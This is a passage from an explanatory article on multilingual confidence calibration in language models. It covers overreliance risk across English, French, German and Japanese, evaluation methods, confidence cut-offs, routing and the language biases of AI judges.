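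University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes a larger survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, over half of whom were unwilling to trust AI. According to BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*, people in emerging economies were more willing to trust it than people in advanced ones. The United States, France, Germany and Japan are all advanced economies, so the survey's main divide doesn't help explain the differences between their languages.

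### The overreliance risk

Reliance leads to mistakes only when the answer is wrong. Rathi and colleagues therefore multiply reliance on strengtheners by the overconfidence rate, the share of answers with a strengthener that are wrong:

$$\text{overreliance risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{strengthener}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{strengthener})$$

For GPT-4o in English, the risk of overreliance is 0.6634 × 0.1126 = 0.0747. Of every 100 answers with a strengthener, about 11 are wrong, and people would rely on about seven of those 11.

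| Overreliance risk | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.47% | 23.64% | 25.20% |
| French | 8.71% | 23.36% | 34.19% |
| German | 9.55% | 41.10% | 47.53% |
| Japanese | 11.72% | 41.93% | 54.95% |

GPT-4o's risk in Japanese was nearly 1.6 times that in English. Errors contributed more to this gap than reliance did, since the model's overconfidence rate was 1.32 times as high in Japanese and people's reliance was 1.19 times as high. In French and German, reliance was below the English average, so GPT-4o's risk was higher only because more of its emphatic answers were wrong.

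These ratios also depend on the pooled English rate. If we instead used each group's own English reliance, as estimated above, the Japanese speakers' risk would be about 1.44 times as high in Japanese as in English, and the French speakers' risk would be about 1.42 times as high in French as in English. Japanese would no longer stand out from French, because the French speakers' low reliance would lower their risk in both languages.

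### How often people see a strengthener

Like the overconfidence rate, the published risk covers only answers with a strengthener and doesn't reflect how often people see one. Multiplying the risk by the share of strengtheners among GPT-4o's markers takes this into account:

| GPT-4o | Risk per answer with a strengthener | Share of markers that are strengtheners | Risk per answer with any marker |
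|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.47% | 42% | 3.1% |
| German | 9.55% | 53% | 5.1% |
| Japanese | 11.72% | At most 41% | At most 4.8% |

Weakeners made up 59% of GPT-4o's markers in Japanese, and some of the rest were moderate markers, so strengtheners made up less than 41%. This part of the risk is therefore lower in Japanese than in German, and it would also be lower than in English if the Japanese share of strengtheners were below about 27%. The French share appears only in a chart.

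The risk from strengtheners might well be highest in Mandarin, which the reliance experiment left out. Strengtheners made up 80% of the markers in Mandarin, and about 18% of the answers containing them were wrong. If people relied on only 35% of these answers, the risk would match the German figure of 5.1%. If they relied on them at the average English rate, it would be about 9.6%.

The ranking also depends on whether responses without a usable marker are counted. GPT-4o produced a marker in 29% of its English responses, 55% of its German ones and 77% of its Japanese ones. As a share of all responses, the risk from strengtheners is about 0.9% in English, 2.8% in German and at most 3.7% in Japanese, so Japanese could rank above German again. But the markers were missing because GPT-4o failed to follow an artificial prompt, so these figures may be a poor guide to how often people meet a strengthener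 in ordinary use.

### Adding up all the markers

People can also rely on wrong answers that contain a hedge, a moderate marker or no marker at all. The full risk adds up every type of wording $m$:

$$R = \sum_{m} P(m) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid m) \times P(\text{rely} \mid m)$$

The three terms are how often the model uses that wording, how often such answers are wrong and how often people rely on them. Rathi and colleagues publish only some of these as numbers:

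| Wording | How often it occurs | How often it is wrong | How often people rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | English, German and Mandarin; otherwise chart only | All five languages | All except Mandarin |
| Moderate marker | Chart only, though 54% in English by subtraction | Chart only | Chart only |
| Weakener | English, French and Japanese; otherwise chart only | Chart only | Chart only |
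| Plain answer | Not measured | Not measured | Chart only |

The missing terms could easily change the ranking. The table below adds invented error rates to the earlier example, where strengtheners made up 20% of Japanese markers. It leaves out plain answers.

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 42% × 11.3% × 66% = 3.1% | 20%* × 14.9% × 79% = 2.3% |
| Moderate marker | 54% × 22%* × 50%* = 5.9% | 21%* × 23%* × 65%* = 3.1% |
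| Weakener | 4% × 30%* × 30%* = 0.4% | 59% × 26%* × 45%* = 6.9% |
| Total | 9.4% | 12.4% |

In this example, people would rely on wrong answers more often in Japanese than in English, and most of those answers would contain a weakener (a hedge). If people relied on each Japanese marker as often as on its English counterpart, the Japanese total would be about 9.0%, slightly below English. Whether Japanese speakers face a higher risk therefore depends largely on how much they rely on weakeners, and the published risk figure excludes that reliance.

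A complete estimate would also have to include plain answers, the most common kind in ordinary use, and how often they are wrong in each language.

### Whether people notice wrong answers

Multiplying the two rates assumes that, for a given wording, people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That had to be true in the experiment, because participants saw no answers. In ordinary use, people may rely less on wrong answers because they recognize them as wrong or find them implausible. An exact calculation would therefore use $P(\text{rely} \mid \text{wrong}, m)$, the rate at which people rely on wrong answers with that wording, instead of the rate for all answers with that wording.

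The difference can be large. Suppose people relied on 70% of the correct English answers that contained a strengthener and 40% of the incorrect ones. Their overall reliance would be about 67%, close to the measured rate, but the risk would be 4.5% instead of 7.47%.

Studies differ on how well people notice mistakes. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, trust ratings were about 2 points lower for inaccurate advice than for accurate advice, a large drop given a baseline of about 5 in the statistical model. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, however, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the language model's explanations.

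The assumption can also make the published risk too low, because models often make mistakes on obscure topics, where readers know little and may be more inclined to accept an answer. Either error could differ between languages, for instance if bilinguals spot a strange answer more easily in their native language.

### From trivia to exam questions

The reliance rates and error rates that make up the risk also come from different tasks. People made their choices on obscure geography questions, while the error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law and medicine. A model that is wrong on 15% of its emphatic exam answers may almost never be wrong about the capital of Malawi, and someone who accepts an AI's answer to a quiz question may still check what it says about a drug.

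In *Rel-A.I.*, people's reliance on English strengtheners differed by 7 points between law and college mathematics. A shift of that size would change GPT-4o's risk in Japanese by about one point. The risk could change far more if a question had serious consequences.

Rathi and colleagues measured reliance on phrases from GPT-4o and also assumed that people would rely on phrases from both Llama models at the same rates. If Llama's typical strengtheners were milder or more emphatic, people might rely on them at a different rate. But Llama's error rates were so high that its risk would still exceed GPT-4o's in every language unless people relied on its phrases much less.

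## How to test confidence across languages

A gap in confidence between two languages may come from the test and not from the model. Mistranslated questions, missing answers and mismatched phrases can all create a gap or hide one. A careful evaluation takes seven steps, each of which prevents a particular mistake:

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask both translated and local questions | Blaming the model for a bad translation or for foreign content |
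| 2. Record ordinary answers as well as prompted markers | Judging everyday wording from an artificial task |
| 3. Have native speakers rate the phrases | Assuming that literal translations sound equally certain |
| 4. Report several scores for each language | Confusing doubt with overconfidence, or a constant guess with insight |
| 5. Try out confidence cut-offs in each language | Assuming that a cut-off chosen in English works elsewhere |
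| 6. Check AI judges against native speakers | Mistaking the judge's bias for the model's |
| 7. Measure what users do with right and wrong answers | Assuming that readers respond to the wording as intended |

### Translated and local questions

In a translated test, a model answers the same questions in every language, so the questions should be equally hard. Translation errors can make a model look worse than it is, but machine translation can also make it look better. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. A decision model is a language model tuned to output a probability for each option in a fixed list, such as "harmful" and "not harmful" for a message. The researchers gave the models the same items in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model.

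| Average accuracy | English | Translated by a language model | Translated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading) | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

On Belebele, the gap between English and the other languages was 4.7 points with human translations and 1.1 with machine translations. Overconfidence was also lower with machine translations. Du and colleagues suggest that machine translations stay closer to the English source and are easier for models than human translations. Errors in the human translations could produce the same pattern, so native speakers should check a sample of both.

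Even a perfectly translated test keeps its foreign content, such as questions about American law in a Japanese test. Native speakers can write questions about local matters instead. But Japanese questions about Japan may be easier than Thai questions about Thailand, so researchers can't compare the scores directly.

Translating locally written questions into English lets researchers compare a model's confidence on the same question in both languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial systems on 622 digital-assistant requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, and on human translations of those requests into English. The systems had to identify what the user wanted. Among requests that a system got right in both versions, the share with at least 90% confidence was 25 to 33 percentage points higher in English.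 Awkward translation into the African languages can't explain this gap, because the requests were originally written in those languages.

### Ordinary answers and prompted ones

Researchers should ask each question once as a user would and once with a request to express certainty, because the two prompts can rank languages differently. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. With a standard prompt, two Qwen3 models wrongly declined fewer solvable problems in Greek than in English, but they declined more in Greek when the prompt encouraged them to flag unsolvable problems.

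The example also shows why researchers should count how often a model declines questions it could have answered. Without this count, a model that declines nearly every question in Greek would seem appropriately cautious.

Researchers should report how often a model failed to produce a usable marker in each language and how accurate its answers were in those cases. In the test by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o's failures left a different set of questions in each language. Comparing two languages only on questions where the model produced a usable marker in both would remove this problem, but it requires a large test.

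Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and GPT-4o produces markers in 29% of its English answers and 77% of its Japanese answers, as Rathi and colleagues found. If failures to produce a marker in one language are unrelated to failures in the other, only about 223 questions will have a marker in both. About 94 of the English answers to those questions will contain a strengthener. If the error rate among those 94 answers is near 11%, its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, more than the 3.6-point difference that Rathi and colleagues found between the two languages.

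### Native speakers' ratings of the phrases

Researchers should collect the phrases a model uses to express confidence in each language and ask native speakers to rate how confident they sound in complete answers. A translated list of English phrases would miss common local ones, and translation could make the others sound more or less confident.

The question that raters answer also matters. When asked "How sure does the speaker sound?", a Japanese rater might give a polite hedge a low score even if they would believe the answer. "How likely is this answer to be right?" is closer to what a user has to decide. With a scale from 0 to 100, raters don't have to sort phrases into moderate markers and strengtheners, a distinction on which raters in the study by Rathi and colleagues often disagreed. Some raters should be bilingual and judge phrases in both languages.

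Answers without a hedge need ratings too, since they are the most common kind. Researchers can then compare each rating with the accuracy of the answers. If Japanese readers gave answers with "to omou" ("I think") a 60% chance of being right, and 80% of those answers were right, the phrase would make the model sound less reliable than it is.

### Four scores for each language

For numerical confidence, accuracy shows how much the model knows in a language. The signed gap shows whether its confidence is too high or too low:

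$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)$$

The confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. On the English versions of translated items, the models that Du and colleagues tested had an average gap of only 0.4 points. In the 13 other languages, their accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average but their confidence only 1.8 points lower. Overconfidence was greater than in English in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. These results are newer and broader evidence of numerical overconfidence outside English than the tests of Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5, although the average increase is small.

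A gap of zero can hide errors that cancel out. A model that is 20 points overconfident on half its answers and 20 points underconfident on the other half has no gap, but its expected calibration error (ECE) can be 20%. The ECE is therefore worth reporting, but not alone. In their tests of Qwen3 8B, Kyriakou and colleagues included a baseline that used only the model's accuracy on the training questions and ignored the answer being judged. Its scores match those of a constant confidence of about 18%.

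| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, average of six languages | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| French-trained probe, tested in French | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.82 |

The baseline's ECE is a third of the probe's, but its AUROC of 0.50 means that its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE is low because it always gives a confidence of 18%, which is close to the share of questions that Qwen3 answered correctly in every language (12% to 26%).

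The Brier score doesn't show how well a constant guess would do either. If a model is right with frequency $a$, giving every answer a confidence of $a$ produces a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. That is about 0.11 at Qwen3's Japanese accuracy of 12% and 0.19 at its English accuracy of 26%. The constant guess would therefore score better in Japanese than in English only because the model is less accurate in Japanese. Researchers can correct for this by reporting how far the Brier score falls below $a(1-a)$ in each language. For the French probe, the constant guess would score about 0.15, so the probe's 0.14 is only a slight improvement. The probe's confidence ranks answers well but is often too high or too low.

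Pooling all languages into one score, as in the published figures for Claude Mythos Preview, would hide these differences. But comparing 50 languages with English one at a time, at the usual 95% level, would flag two or three differences even if none existed. Yao and colleagues therefore widened their margins of error so that all 50 comparisons would hold at once with 95% probability. They also resampled each question together with all its translations, because answers to the same question in different languages aren't independent.

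### One cut-off, two error rates

Many applications show an answer only if the model's confidence is above a cut-off. In the following invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions in English and the same 1,000 in another language:

| Confidence | English: answers | English: wrong | Other language: answers | Other language: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 25 | 350 | 28 |
| 85% | 300 | 39 | 250 | 60 |
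| 60% | 200 | 80 | 400 | 200 |

With a cut-off of 80%, the application shows 800 English answers, of which 64 (8%) are wrong. In the other language it shows 600, of which 88 (about 15%) are wrong. Raising the cut-off for that language to 90% lowers the error rate to 8%, but the application then hides 650 answers, including 390 correct ones.

Du and colleagues found the same problem in real models. For each model, they chose the lowest cut-off that made 95% of the accepted English answers right, then applied it to the other languages:

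| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence from English | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 93.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 points | −2.4 points | 91.8% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |

In Tamil, 10% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 5% in English, even though the cut-off accepted fewer answers in Tamil (80%, compared with 85%). The Tamil average also combines two distinct groups of models. The eight built on Qwen3.8 were 14 to 18 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while the other 17 were only 3 to 6 points less accurate. Developers therefore need results for the model they use.

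A separate cut-off for each language restores the accuracy but requires questions with known answers. With 50 such questions per language, an average of 93.7% of accepted answers to new questions were right, and with 200, 94.7% were. The models also had to withhold more answers, responding to only 73% of questions on average across languages. They answered 60% in Tamil because their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in that language.

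### Right answers that users never see

A cut-off can also treat languages unequally even when the error rates are low in all of them. In their main test, Yao and colleagues sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages to systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, with a confidence cut-off of 90%. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly interpreted "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese. An application with this cut-off would accept the English request and send the other two to a person.

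| Requests above the cut-off | English | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% |

At most 8.2% of the accepted requests were wrong in any language, so a test that counted only errors would have missed most of the difference. So would the ECE. For gpt-6-luna, it differed from the English value by at most 1.8 points in every language, and none of these differences was statistically detectable. To find the problem, researchers have to count the right answers that the cut-off holds back:

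$$\text{right but withheld} = \text{accuracy} - \text{share accepted} \times (1 - \text{error rate among accepted})$$

For gpt-6-luna in English this is 78% − 59% × 0.949, or about 22% of all requests. In Swahili it was 32%.

Even with a cut-off fitted to each language for a target of 5% errors, the systems still accepted 17 to 19 percentage points more requests in English than in the average other language. About half the fitted cut-offs led to more than 5% errors on new requests, although the average error rate was only slightly above the target. A developer who must stay below 5% in every language therefore needs a safety margin. Translating each request into English reduced the gap to about 1 point at the 90% cut-off, but the systems still accepted more English requests when all languages had the same error target.

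Choosing an option from a list is simpler than answering an open question, so these percentages may not carry over to chatbots. Alfarano and colleagues analyse cut-offs for a case closer to chatbot use, where models write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Feng, Shi and colleagues also report uneven results for existing methods that make chat models decline when they lack knowledge, with performance gaps of up to 20.5% between high-resource and low-resource languages (*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*).

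### Who gets the larger model

Whether low confidence hurts users depends on what happens to the uncertain questions. In the systems above, a person handles them, so the user may have to wait. Another common design, called routing, passes them to a larger and more accurate model.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested routing in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of small and larger models on three tests. They ranked the questions from all four languages together by the small model's confidence and passed the lowest-ranked half to the larger model. The larger model received 44% of the English questions and between 51% and 53% of those in each of the other languages. Compared with passing on half the questions in every language, this lowered English accuracy by an average of 1.35 points and raised accuracy in the other languages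 by between 0.26 and 0.56 points.

English had the smallest share in five of the nine combinations of test and model family, Bangla in three and Urdu in one. The difference between the most and least favoured languages ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points. Equalizing the shares removed this difference with no detectable change in overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations.

Routing equal shares of questions can't help when confidence is uninformative. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, low confidence was barely better than chance at predicting which errors the larger model would correct (an AUROC of 0.51). The small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time on the fifth of their answers in which they were most confident. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger systems may route questions better.

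### AI judges

Grading by hand thousands of open-ended answers in many languages is expensive, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. A judge that makes different mistakes in different languages will distort every score that depends on accuracy.

Kyriakou and colleagues had two native speakers per language check 50 answers that GPT-4.1 models had graded. The grades matched the speakers' judgments on about 90% of answers overall but on fewer in Japanese, where nearly all the grading mistakes were right answers marked wrong. Such mistakes lower the measured accuracy and make the tested model look more overconfident in Japanese than it is. Uneven grading across languages may be widespread. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that when Fu and Liu tested five models as judges in 25 languages, the verdicts agreed poorly across languages, with an average Fleiss'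 kappa of about 0.3.

The wording of an answer can also affect a judge's verdict. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) introduces PolyJudge-Uncertain, a set of short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each answer has an assertive and a hedged version. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also given the correct answer.

In a pilot with 80 answers, the judge accepted 19 of 20 right answers with assertive wording but only 12 of 20 with a hedge. This apparent strong bias against hedging was based on few answers, and some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. After Datta and Baitalik rewrote the sentence templates and expanded the set to 5,120 answers, the judge accepted more than 99.8% of right answers with either wording.

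A preference for assertive wording remained when the judge compared two answers:

| Pair (1,280 of each kind) | Assertive answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the judge's preference for the assertive one may be reasonable, since a reader might also prefer a right answer that sounds sure. By the same reasoning, the judge should prefer the hedged answer when both are wrong, but it usually called those pairs a tie. When it did choose, it picked the assertive answer almost four times as often as the hedged one. A developer who trained a model on such comparisons would reward it for dropping hedges and almost never for adding them. The study tested only one judge on very short answers, so other judges may behave differently.

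Judges that give scores can have the opposite weakness, in which comparisons look sound but the scores depend on the language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that judges gave systematically different scores to texts with the same meaning across 23 languages. When researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame and applied the English cut-off, the share the judge accepted rose from 50% to 75%. Researchers therefore need to test a judge in the format they will use and have native speakers check a sample in every language.

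### What users do with the answers

To measure overreliance, researchers should show people complete answers that the researchers know to be right or wrong, vary the wording at random, and attach a penalty to both mistakes and checking. Recording reliance on right and wrong answers separately would avoid the overreliance risk's built-in assumption that people rely on both equally.

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs a participant 4 points and checking costs 1 point, with points convertible into pay. If checking always finds the right answer, relying is better only when an answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. The table shows the average points that people would lose needlessly if they relied on 60% of hedged answers in each of two languages:

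| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers that are right | 60% | 80% |
| Average loss from relying on one | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Loss from checking one | 1 point | 1 point |
| Better choice | Check | Rely |
| Needless loss per hedged answer | 0.36 points | 0.08 points |

People rely on the model's answers equally often in languages A and B, but they rely too much in A and check too much in B. The needless loss reflects this difference, so it allows a fair comparison between languages.

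A group without AI help would show how many of the same mistakes people make on their own. Participants should include both bilinguals and people who mainly use one language.

### Showing numbers instead of words

If phrases are hard to match across languages, a model could show a percentage instead. "70%" needs no translation, and adding numerical ranges to the IPCC's phrases made readers' interpretations more similar across 17 languages.

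But a percentage that everyone understands can still be far too high, as Qwen3 8B's was in Japanese. Showing it would make the model's mistakes more persuasive. Even an accurate percentage may not change what people do. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, showing a single percentage for the whole answer didn't make people significantly more accurate.

The main advantage of numerical confidence is that developers can correct it without studying how readers interpret each phrase. Du and colleagues used 500 questions with known answers in each language to adjust their models' probabilities, which lowered the average expected calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. Reusing the English adjustment in other languages left the models underconfident by 2.1 points. Correcting 50 languages this way would take 25,000 graded answers for each model. The adjustment also doesn't help separate right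 answers from wrong ones.

Showing a confidence phrase with a number is better than showing either alone, provided that developers have checked the number in that language. The phrase helps readers who find percentages hard to use, and the number limits how differently readers can interpret the phrase. To test whether the combination reduces overreliance, the experiment with right and wrong answers could compare phrases, numbers and both in each language.
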